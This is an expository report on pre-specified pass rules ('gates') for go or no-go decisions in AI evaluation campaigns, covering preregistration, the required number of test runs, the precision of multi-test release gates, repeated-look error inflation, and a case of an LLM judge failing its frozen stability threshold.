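# Pre-specified gates for go or no-go decisions in large AI evaluation campaigns

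## What a gated evaluation campaign is

An AI evaluation campaign is a planned set of tests that runs several AI models on several scenarios under one protocol. A scenario is one test situation or one family of similar tasks. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run campaigns to compare models, estimate what a model can do, or judge whether it is fit for some use. In the plan, every model attempts every scenario, and each pairing of a model and a scenario is a cell. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so a cell usually holds several repeated runs.

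A gate is a pass rule that the organisers write down before they see the data it governs. It has a measure, a threshold and a consequence. For example, a gate might be that the organisers will publish no comparison if fewer than 90% of the cells produce valid data. Freezing a gate means putting it in a dated form that others can check, such as a file in a public archive, so that nobody can change it later without leaving a trace.

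### Why the rule comes before the results

The data from a finished campaign can usually support more than one result, depending on which prompts evaluators count, how they treat refusals and outliers, and which average they report. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran a simulation to see how much such choices can change a conclusion. The simulated experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 defensible ways of setting up and analysing the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to none to anchoring in reverse.

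Choosing a measure after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested whether a language model judge would rank ten candidate answers the same way the next day. They sent 100 requests again, unchanged to the byte, after at least 24 hours. Their rule, fixed in advance, required the complete ranking to stay the same in at least 99% of cases, but it stayed the same in only 78 of the 100. On the same replies, the judge put the same candidate first 95 times and kept 98.6% of candidate pairs in the same order. Neither figure reaches 99%, but a team free to pick both the measure and the threshold after seeing these results could have chosen "at least 95% agreement on the top candidate" and announced a pass. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out such a substitution in advance, and they reported a failure.

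Organisers may still look at other cut-offs, provided they say so. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) studies what else changes when someone removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The team defined low-confidence decisions in advance as those at or below 0.45, and their prediction about these decisions failed. They then tried 0.60, found that for one model the effect ran opposite to the prediction, and published both results, labelling the second exploratory.

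Vaccaro argues that cheap reruns make it easy to search until something works, and that the published paper shows no trace of the search. This is a reply to researchers who doubt that pre-specification is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, since anyone can run it again. A harder objection is that a team can explore widely first and then register only the version that succeeded. Vaccaro proposes making teams disclose their pilot history, which depends on honesty. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) relies less on trust. Its team registered a protocol on 25 March 2026 and ran the confirmatory test on a model released after that date, so nobody on the team could have tried the model beforehand.

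### The parts of a gate

Zhu and Zhang describe their gates in a fixed format: the statistic, the threshold, the denominator, the handling of invalid data, the record showing the date of the freeze, and the outcome. In a campaign with several people and a budget, the team also has to decide who applies the rule and what happens next.

The measure has to be something a stranger could compute, such as "the share of rankings that match exactly" rather than "the judge is reliable". The denominator defines which cases belong in the total, and that choice alone can determine whether the gate passes. If a team plans 1,000 runs, 900 return an answer and 855 of those are correct, the score is 95% of the answers received or 85.5% of the runs planned. A 90% threshold would be met on the first calculation but missed on the second. Zhu and Zhang kept all 100 replays in the total, including the 22 whose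 ranking had drifted.

The threshold is the number that separates pass from fail. Some thresholds limit how much data can be missing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), a study of comments on proposed software changes, checked its collected records against GitHub's own counts. The records fell short by 0.30%, within the limit of 1%. How strict a threshold should be depends on error rates, which evaluators can calculate before running any tests.

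It matters both when the team freezes the rule and when it applies it. Teams often freeze the rule later than the word "preregistered" suggests. Farrag froze the analysis plan after seeing estimates from an earlier round of the same study, and says so. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) put every series of experiments behind a gate, but the team drafted the first gate while its run was under way, before anyone had read a sample. Both rules still limit what the team can do with later data, but they give weaker protection than a rule written before any data exist.

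The decision can be made by a script, the team or an outsider. A script leaves the least room for bargaining, but it cannot handle an event its writers did not foresee. The honesty study had an independent audit before one of its later gates was ratified, and under its rules any unlogged deviation voids the gate.

A threshold works as a gate only if missing it has a consequence. Zhu and Zhang note that many earlier studies of language-model judges report how consistently a judge agrees with itself, but they found none in which a poor result could end the study. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes beyond pass or fail. Before any measurement, it archived a claim template for each possible outcome and a failure branch to follow if a criterion was missed.

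### Three decisions a gate can govern

Some gates determine whether the full run starts. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a team that first registered a small capability test, which cost $8.76 to run. The team registered and ran the full grid of experiments only after all three checks in the test passed. The refusal study also had a start gate, under which its second dataset of stock-market decisions would run only if the first showed an effect. The team originally judged that gate on data that included a faulty run, which could have led to the wrong decision. It later discarded the faulty run, and the decision stood because the clean data also met the criterion.

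Other gates determine what organisers may claim once a campaign has finished. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models write more similar programs from a verbal theory when it is given as structured instructions rather than ordinary prose. Before the experiment, Panossian froze the wording that each outcome would permit. When the hypothesis failed, the permitted sentence was that it "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" (SPECFORM is the name of the trial), followed by every failed criterion.

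A release gate determines whether a model goes to users. For example, a company might commit to holding back any model that completes more than a stated share of dangerous tasks until it has added safeguards. The arithmetic can be the same as for a claim gate, but the consequences of an error differ. A wrong pass at the start wastes money, and a wrong pass on a claim misleads readers, though they can dispute it in print. A wrong pass at release gives users a model that should have been held back. A threshold that suits a research claim may therefore be far too lenient or far too strict for a release.

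### Validity gates and outcome gates

A validity gate is a check on whether the test worked, while an outcome gate is a check on the test's result. The ranking rule that failed at 78% was a validity gate because it applied to the judge, which was Zhu and Zhang's measuring instrument. After it failed, they never reached the scientific question they had built the judge to answer.

Panossian required validity to be judged before the scientific result, because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look just like a genuine null result. If an integrity check fails, the verdict is INVALID and nobody may draw a scientific conclusion. If the run is valid but misses any of 27 criteria, the verdict is NOT_SUPPORTED. The verdict is SUPPORTED only if a valid run meets all 27 criteria under two different ways of scaling the data. The fixed order also stops researchers from deciding, after seeing the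 numbers, whether a fault invalidates the run.

The trial then ran into that problem. It had two stages with 13 validity gates each, and the second stage failed the gate requiring every sample to finish on its first attempt. Three runs had timed out while checking stored timestamp files, and Panossian repeated them. The frozen scheme classes a breach of the single-attempt rule as INVALID, and the software recorded that result. The paper instead treats the stage as valid and reports NOT_SUPPORTED, on the ground that the fault did not affect the data. That reading is sensible and did not help the hypothesis, but it relies on a judgement about whether the fault mattered, which the frozen rule did not allow. Gates that distinguished faults in the data from faults in record-keeping would have avoided the problem.

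Some schemes add a verdict for evidence too thin to support any answer. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) tests whether a neural network uses a signal that can be read from its internals. The protocol returns "Undetermined" when coverage of the required evidence is 80% or less, when the leading verdict is ahead of the next by 0.10 or less, or when the necessary gates fail or conflict. It was tried on 41 cases with known answers. In the 34 cases where the network did not use the signal, the full protocol wrongly declared use once. Experiments that intervened on the signal, judged without the gates, produced 7 such errors, and treating every readable signal as used produced 13. The full protocol also found all 7 genuine cases, and it abstained on 6 of the 41. The sample is small, but it gives some direct evidence that gates can prevent false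 claims without missing true ones.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice has its oldest origin in acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed for industry in the 1920s. An inspector tests a random sample from a batch of goods and rejects the batch if the number of defects exceeds a limit set beforehand. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University worked out how an inspector could stop testing as soon as there was enough evidence. Clinical trials similarly adopted planned early looks at the data. Stuart Pocock in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, published thresholds for each look that keep the overall risk of a false positive at its planned level. An independent committee commonly reviews the interim results. Psychology adopted preregistration later, under pressure. Vaccaro cites the 2015 replication project,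 in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. AI evaluation has borrowed mostly from psychology, by adopting the dated public plan. Zhu and Zhang looked for an earlier language-model evaluation that had followed the industrial routine, which is to measure the instrument's noise, calculate how often the rule would pass, and only then set the threshold, but they found none.

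### Whether a shared standard exists

AI evaluation has no shared standard for gates. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that there is not even a generally established protocol for conducting AI evaluations, beyond the practices of the leading developers. They propose a voluntary protocol with six phases. Evaluators state success criteria in the first phase, register the plan at the end of the third, before they collect data, and explain every deviation in the final report.

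Official guidance is voluntary as well, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a guide to automated benchmark tests. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which followed in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has the backing of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and why, but it does not cover how to interpret the results, which is the step where a gate applies.

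Each team therefore writes its own rules in its own words, so readers have to work out how the terms correspond before comparing two gated campaigns. Panossian uses NOT_SUPPORTED where the study of agent economies uses "clean negative". That study also has a third verdict, "CAP", for runs that are neither a pass nor a clean negative.

### An invented campaign

The calculations later in this report use an invented campaign that tests 10 models on 12 scenarios. Each of the 120 model-scenario pairs, or cells, has ten runs under condition A and ten under condition B, for 2,400 runs in all. The conditions might be two sets of safety instructions, and the score is the percentage of runs in which the model behaves as intended. The organisers hope to claim that condition A scores at least 3 percentage points higher than condition B on average.

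They freeze three gates. A script computes the measures, and a reviewer who took no part in the testing signs the verdicts.

| Gate | Measure | Threshold | When checked | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Valid cells as a share of the 120 planned | At least 90%, or 108 cells | After the runs, before comparing A with B | No comparison of A and B |
| Distinct models | Effective number of models | At least 3 | After the runs, before comparing A with B | Claim covers only the ten named models |
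| Dropped scenario | Average advantage of A, recomputed 12 times with a different scenario left out each time | At least 3 points every time | After comparing A with B | No general claim; report names the scenarios that matter |

The effective number is how many independent models would provide as much information as the ten tested. For ten closely related models, it might be only slightly more than one. The completion and distinctness rules are validity gates, while the dropped-scenario rule is an outcome gate. The plan has gaps. It does not specify how many of a cell's 20 runs can be missing before the cell becomes invalid. The campaign could also lose all 12 cells for one model and still pass the completion gate, with exactly 108 cells left.

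## Calculations of how strict a pass rule must be

Organisers can calculate a gate's error rates for any assumed level of true quality before they run any tests. The false-pass rate is the probability that the gate passes something it should stop, and the false-fail rate is the probability that it stops something it should pass. Both depend on the threshold, the number of runs and the true quality of what is being tested. A gate's operating characteristic is its probability of passing at every level of true quality, so it contains both error rates.

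The completion gate in the invented campaign requires valid data from at least 108 of the 120 cells. If each cell independently has a 95% chance of producing valid data, the campaign passes about 99% of the time. At 90%, which is exactly the threshold, it passes about 58% of the time, and at 85% about 8%. Organisers who cannot accept an 8% chance of passing a campaign with 85% reliability need a higher threshold or more cells.

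### The zero-failure rule

The simplest gate for a dangerous behaviour is to run n tests and pass the model only if none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the evaluators want a model that fails 1% of the time to slip through no more than 5% of the time. They need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

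and so 299 runs. A model with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass. After 299 clean runs, the evaluators can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes how the procedure performs on bad models. It is not the probability that this particular model is acceptable, which also depends on how common bad models are.

After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence c is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, and lists how many failure-free runs are needed for three limits at 95% confidence: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs. Under R-BED, evaluators set the highest tolerable failure rate before the test and accept the safety claim only if the upper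 limit is at or below that rate. If the test has no failures but too few runs to meet this condition, the claim is "Unresolved", which does not count as safe.

Existing safety benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but much too small to detect rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did the calculations for eight public test sets. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of completing all 520 without a harmful response. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59.4%. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed for that rate. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, the rule would require about 300,000 runs without a failure, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of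 evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### Good models that fail the gate

The zero-failure rule controls only false passes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. Allowing some failures makes such a model more likely to pass, but it takes more runs to keep the same limit on false passes. The table gives the chance of passing each of three gates that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass about 5% of the time.

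| True failure rate | 299 runs, no failures allowed | 473 runs, up to 1 allowed | 3,129 runs, up to 22 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | over 99% |

The run count for the largest gate comes from a standard formula in Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing systems such as obstacle detectors for trains. It fixes both error rates in advance. If p₀ is the highest tolerable failure rate, p the rate the developer expects, α the false-fail rate and β the false-pass rate, then

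n ≥ [z(1−α)·√(p(1−p)) + z(1−β)·√(p₀(1−p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

where z is the matching point on the normal curve, 1.645 for a 5% error. Setting p₀ to 1%, p to 0.5% and both errors to 5% gives 3,129 runs. Telling a model at half the limit from a model at the limit therefore takes about ten times as much testing as the zero-failure rule. If the developer expects a failure rate far below the limit, the small gate is adequate.

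How low each error rate should be depends on how much harm the errors do. In Kaur's version of the calculation, L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay, and O is the odds before testing that the model is unsafe. The test has to shift those odds towards safety by a factor of at least L × O before release has the lower expected loss. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a factor of 100. It takes 915 prompts with no harmful responses to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by that factor, and 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%.

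### When 299 runs are worth fewer

All of these counts assume independent runs, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template, and a model that handles one member of a family tends to handle the rest. Kaur applies a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 runs then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly when clustering is strong.

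Repeated runs of one prompt and attacks by a human expert raise the same problem. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the previous one, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or a new random seed.

The runs also have to resemble the cases that matter. Wiesbrock gives the hypothetical example of an image recogniser that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. If the test mixture doesn't match the cases that matter, adding more images in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

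*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds and tests gates that check whether an AI agent has really finished a task. The gates accepted none of 209 deliberately broken items, which put an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate at which they accept broken work. However, the team had repaired the gates using the same collection of defects. When it froze the gates and tested them on a new family of defects, they accepted 23.3%. The 1.8% limit was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the kinds of defect in the original collection.

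### Passing r of k tests

Release decisions often involve many candidate models and several tests, so a low false-pass rate may not be enough. Suppose a company screens 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones with a gate that wrongly passes 1% of the unacceptable ones. About 10 unacceptable models pass, along with at most 10 acceptable ones, so about half or more of the models that pass are unacceptable. The company needs to know the gate's precision, which is the chance that a model that passes is acceptable.

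Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how precision depends on the pass rule. A candidate takes k tests and clears the gate if it passes at least r of them. An unacceptable candidate passes any one test with probability p, the miss rate, and an acceptable candidate fails any one test with probability η, the false-alarm rate. Mandatory requirements need their own gates, since an r-of-k rule would let a candidate clear the gate without meeting them.

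The tests can make the same mistakes. Pollanen represents this with a hidden number θ for each candidate, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a bad candidate, θ measures how well its flaw hides from the whole set of tests. For a good one, it measures how clearly the tests recognise its quality. On each test the candidate's latent (unobserved) score is

√ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε

where ε is fresh random noise for every test, and the candidate passes if the score exceeds a cut-off c. The correlation ρ controls how much the tests have in common. At 0 they err independently, and close to 1 they nearly always agree. Pollanen chooses one cut-off for bad candidates and another for good ones so that the single-test error rates come out at p and η.

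For a candidate with a given θ, the tests are independent, and the chance of passing each one is

π(θ) = Φ((√ρ · θ − c) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over all values of θ gives the clearance integral, the probability that a candidate clears the gate:

G = ∫ Pr[Bin(k, π(θ)) ≥ r] φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the normal density. With the bad candidates' cut-off, G is the gate's false-pass rate, q. With the good candidates' cut-off, it is the share of good models the gate keeps, σ, so the false-fail rate is 1 − σ. If the pool holds Ω bad candidates for every good one, then

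precision = 1 / (1 + Ω · q/σ)

A target of 99% precision with 100 bad candidates per good one requires q/σ to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the tests are independent, a bad model passes each one with probability p = 0.3, and a good model fails each one with probability η = 0.05. If the gate requires a pass on all 8 tests, a bad model clears it with probability 0.3⁸, or 0.0000656, and a good one with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.663. From 1,000 bad and 10 good candidates, the gate clears on average 0.07 bad models and 6.6 good ones, for a precision of 99.0%. With 7 tests the precision is 97.0%, so 8 is the minimum.

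### Why the most lenient adequate gate is best

Pollanen proves that precision rises with every extra pass the gate requires, provided that ρ is the same for good and bad candidates. When candidates are grouped by how many tests they passed, the groups with higher counts contain a larger share of good models. Raising the requirement from r to r + 1 removes the group that passed exactly r tests. That group has the smallest share of good models of any that met the old requirement, so precision rises among the candidates that remain.

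A team that looks only at precision will always end up requiring a pass on every test, however many good models that removes. Pollanen's rule is to choose the smallest number of required passes, r, that meets the precision target. A stricter gate can never keep more good models, so this choice keeps the most of any gate that meets the target. If no r meets the target, the rule treats the design as infeasible and does not fall back on the strictest gate.

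With 20 independent tests and the error rates above, requiring 15 passes gives 99.6% precision and keeps practically every good model. Requiring all 20 raises precision further but keeps only 36% of good models. The share of passes needed for the 99% target falls as the number of independent tests grows, to 24 out of 40 and 41 out of 80.

A pass-all gate rejects more good models as the suite grows, because each added test is another chance to fail and later passes cannot offset a failure. If a good model has a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all of 20 tests 36% of the time and all of 100 tests less than 1% of the time. Panossian's rule that a hypothesis must meet all 27 criteria has this form. Correlation between tests slows the decline, but in Pollanen's model the share of good models that pass still tends to zero as tests are added. The share of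 bad models that pass falls faster, so a very large suite can have almost perfect precision while passing almost no models.

### What correlation costs

Correlated tests require a stricter gate. A flaw that has escaped several tests will probably escape the next one, so each additional pass is weaker evidence. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, a 20-test suite needs 19 passes to reach 99% precision, and it keeps 74% of the good models. At 0.3, Pollanen finds no adequate gate for suites of 10, 20 or 40 tests. With 80 tests, only the pass-all gate is adequate, and it rejects 72% of the good models. With 20 tests and a ρ of 0.3, a pass-all gate keeps 56% of the good models, compared with 36% when tests are independent, but it lets through so many more bad ones that precision drops to 86%.

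When only a pass-all gate can work, the team can still add tests. The table shows how many it would need, assuming the same error rates and 100 bad candidates for every good one.

| Latent correlation | Tests for 90% precision | Good models kept | Tests for 99% precision | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
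| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a team would have to run 5,182 tests on each candidate to reach 99% precision, and only 9.7% of good models would pass. Lowering the target to 90% reduces the suite to 272 tests and roughly triples the number that pass. Most teams would therefore gain more from finding tests that fail in different ways than from adding more of the same kind. Pollanen also shows that a single effective number of independent tests, a summary often used for correlated models, generally cannot reproduce both q and σ, because correlation changes them by different amounts.

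### A case with 500 checkpoints

Pollanen works through an example in which a team's training has produced 500 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Experience suggests that 10 of them are acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2 without having measured it.

| Passes required | Precision if correlation is 0.2 | Expected bad releases | Precision if correlation is 0.4 | Expected bad releases |
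|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 0.569 | 7.2 | 0.265 | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.792 | 2.3 | 0.402 | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.937 | 0.4 | 0.616 | 4.3 |

No available gate meets a 99% precision target, even under the team's own assumption about correlation. The best one requires all 12 passes and has a precision of 0.937. If the team releases under that gate, it accepts a lower standard, and Pollanen wants it to do so openly. If the true correlation is 0.4, the same gate has a precision of 0.616 and clears about ten times as many bad checkpoints as it would under the team's assumption.

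The mistaken correlation lowers precision by 0.32, while relaxing the gate from 12 passes to 11 at the assumed correlation lowers it by 0.15. The number of tests needed is even more sensitive to the correlation. A pass-all suite for this pool would need 22 tests to reach 99% if the correlation is 0.2, and 216 if it is 0.4. A team in this position would learn more from measuring the correlation than from debating whether to require 11 passes or 12.

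### Certifying a gate from labelled data

Teams can avoid the latent-factor model if they have enough candidates whose true status they know. Pollanen's certificate works as follows. The team fixes the tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of J gates without looking at the labelled sample. It runs the labelled candidates through every gate on the list. For each gate it calculates an upper limit U on the false-pass rate and a lower limit L on the share of good models kept, using exact binomial limits. The precision is then at least

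L / (L + Ω · U)

The team picks the most lenient gate for which this figure meets the target. Searching a shortlist of J gates involves 2J limits, any of which could be wrong by chance, so the team allows each limit only 1/(2J) of the total error probability. With 20 gates and a total error probability of 5%, each limit may be wrong with probability at most 0.00125.

The data requirement is very large. Suppose the target is 99%, there are 100 bad candidates per good one, and the team has established that the gate keeps at least 30% of the good models. Even if no bad candidate passes, the team needs about 221,000 labelled bad candidates. If the gate keeps only 9.7% of the good models, it needs about 682,000. These candidates must be independent and typical of those the gate will be used on, so thousands of checkpoints from one training run cannot count as separate observations.

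The requirement is this large mostly because good candidates are rare. By the same formula, a pool with equal numbers of good and bad candidates would need about 2,200 labelled bad ones in the 30% case. Freezing a single gate in advance, which leaves no shortlist to search, reduces the 221,000 to about 122,000.

### Why repeated looks inflate false passes

The calculations so far assume that the team applies the gate once, after a number of runs it chose beforehand. In practice, people look at results as they arrive and are tempted to stop when the results look good. Random noise moves the running score above and below its true value, so each extra look is another chance for the score to pass by luck. If the team stops at the first pass, it doesn't collect the later runs that could bring the score back down.

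In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate in trials of two equally good treatments. A test with a 5% false-positive rate at a single look has a 14% rate over five looks, 19% over ten and 37% over a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. Using a stricter significance level at each look, 1.58% for five planned looks or 1.06% for ten, brings the overall rate back to 5%. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the difference at the fifth look was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so the correct verdict was "interesting but inconclusive".

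Repeated checking also raises the error rate on AI leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of the simulations. With a single planned check, their error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

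Release loops can carry a higher risk of a false release, because each round may produce a new candidate with another chance of a lucky score. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that if the system cannot do a task and every check has at least a 5% chance of a misleading pass, the chance of a false release within 20 checks is at least 63%.

### Always-valid methods

Pocock's correction requires the team to fix the number of looks in advance, whereas always-valid methods let it look after every run and stop at any time. These methods measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that the model is bad. If the model is bad, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however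 many bets there are. A gate with a 5% false-pass rate therefore passes the model when the wealth reaches 20.

The zero-failure rule is a gate of this kind. Suppose the claim is that the model fails at least 1% of the time, and the gambler stakes everything on each run being clean. At fair odds, a clean run multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/0.99, and a failure reduces it to zero. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean runs. Because the first failure ends the test, evaluators can check the results after every run without raising the false-pass rate. If they start again after a failure, that guarantee no longer holds. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the chance of a false accept grows with repeated attempts at the same gate. A bad model that gets five fresh attempts at a gate with a 5% false-pass rate has a 23% chance of passing.

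A more cautious gambler can survive a failure. One who stakes half of the money each time needs 595 clean runs to reach 20. Each failure halves the money and adds about 138 to the number of clean runs needed. Practical methods spread the money over several stake sizes, because nobody knows the best one in advance.

Cho and Sun applied the idea to a coding system that writes ten successive programs for each task and must decide when to release one. The system has each program's score on 30 visible tests, while another 70 hidden tests determine whether the program is correct. A high score on the visible tests is weak evidence by itself, since 24 of the 170 high-scoring wrong programs in a reference pool passed all 30. Cho and Sun therefore compare each new score with the pool, convert the comparison into a bet and accumulate the winnings.

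The test of the method used 30 tasks the system never solved, where every release is an error, and 148 tasks it solved at least once. The permitted false-release rate is α.

| Stopping rule | Released on unsolved tasks | Released on solved tasks | Average step of release, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| Stable test score | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.5 |
| Single comparison with the pool, α = 0.20 | 6.7% | 99.3% | 1.4 |
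| Single comparison with the pool, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | none released |
| Always-valid, α = 0.20 | 3.3% | 80.4% | 4.3 |
| Always-valid, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77.0% | 6.3 |
| Always-valid, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74.3% | 7.2 |

The always-valid rule avoided nearly all false releases and still released on about three quarters of the solved tasks, but it took longer. The single comparison at 0.10 never released anything, because even a perfect visible score was not rare enough among the wrong programs. Zero false releases on only 30 unsolved tasks puts the upper limit on the true rate at 9.5%, so the experiment barely confirms the 10% guarantee and cannot confirm the 5% one. The guarantee also assumes that wrong programs in use score no better than those in the pool, which may stop being true if the model or task changes.

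Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use similar mathematics in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* to decide when a developer has tested enough. Their method tracks an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop testing once that limit falls below a chosen value.

Letting a team check results at any time need not reduce statistical power much. Khosravi and Huo used real leaderboard data to compare their always-valid method with the strongest conventional one at a single planned look, halfway through the questions. Their method settled about as many pairwise comparisons or more on five of six benchmarks and fell four percentage points behind on the sixth. Conventional methods settle more at earlier planned looks. A team that expects to watch a dashboard therefore has reason to use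 an always-valid method, but there is little reason to go beyond Pocock's correction if the team can commit to a few scheduled looks.

### Where the inputs come from

Pollanen calculated these figures for chosen values, and nobody has checked them against a working release process. The calculations assume that all tests have the same error rates and share a single source of error. Real suites may have several sources, for example when some tests reuse the same data and others probe the same skill. Dependence between tests can also help. In one of Pollanen's examples, good models get the same result on two tests and bad models get opposite results, so the two results together separate the models perfectly, even though each test alone is useless.

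The inputs to these formulas are hard to obtain. A team needs models it knows to be unacceptable to estimate the miss rate, and models it knows to be acceptable to estimate the false-alarm rate. It also has to measure the correlation between tests separately within each group. Public leaderboards cannot provide this correlation because they mix strong and weak models, and strong models do well on most tests whether or not the tests share blind spots. A team can use a pilot to measure the noise in each test and to simulate a gate, but neither step shows which models are truly acceptable.

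Most campaigns have few models and no such labels. Even if the organisers of the invented campaign knew that five of their ten models were unacceptable, and a proposed gate stopped all five, the gate's false-pass rate could still be as high as 45% by the zero-failure formula.

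## A case report of thresholds fixed before the instrument was measured

The error calculation for a gate depends on accurate noise figures. Zhu and Zhang's audit, published in September 2026, describes a team that set its thresholds without those figures. The team used a language model as a measuring instrument and ran two preregistered campaigns, which together made 52,988 request attempts. In each campaign, the team had to show that the instrument was stable before addressing the research question. Both campaigns failed at that gate, and Zhu and Zhang concluded afterwards that no instrument of this kind could have met either threshold.

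### The task and the judge

The tasks were arithmetic problems with exact answers. In the first campaign, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 problems, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus acted as the judge. The judge saw a problem with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of one solution, and had to reply with one of two letters, one meaning "correct". Zhu and Zhang recorded the probability the judge assigned to each letter rather than the letter it chose. They scored each solution from 0 to 1 by dividing the probability of the "correct" letter by the sum of the two probabilities, then ranked each problem's four solutions by score.

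The first version of this score failed because it depended on which meaning was assigned to each letter. When Zhu and Zhang repeated questions with the letters' meanings swapped, the rankings tended to reverse. The median Spearman's rank correlation between the original and swapped rankings was −0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, about 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means opposite orders. Zhu and Zhang then asked every question twice, once with each assignment of meanings, and averaged the two results.

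The full run with the averaged score made 3,312 calls and remeasured about a tenth of the cases. The gate required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings, but the result was 0.400. Of the 31 groups of four solutions with a defined correlation, 29 were below the threshold. With four solutions and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, so a group could reach 0.90 only if its order did not change. The correlation falls to 0.4 when, for example, the third solution moves up to first place.

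For the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang dropped the scores and had the judge rank ten candidate solutions. In the next-day replay, 78 of 100 rankings were unchanged, but the gate required 99%. Many users would expect identical replies, because Zhu and Zhang had set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word every time. If the replays are independent, a judge whose true agreement rate is exactly 99% fails this gate about 26% of the time. A judge with a rate of 80.5%, the rate Zhu and Zhang later measured for theirs, would pass about once in 100 million attempts.

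### What the execution records showed

The delivery records showed no sign of a problem. Zhu and Zhang checked the replayed requests with hashes, short codes that change if any byte of a file changes.

| Check | Repeated rankings | Next-day replay |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 3,312 of 3,312 | 100 of 100 |
| Retries, transport errors, refusals | 0 | 0 |
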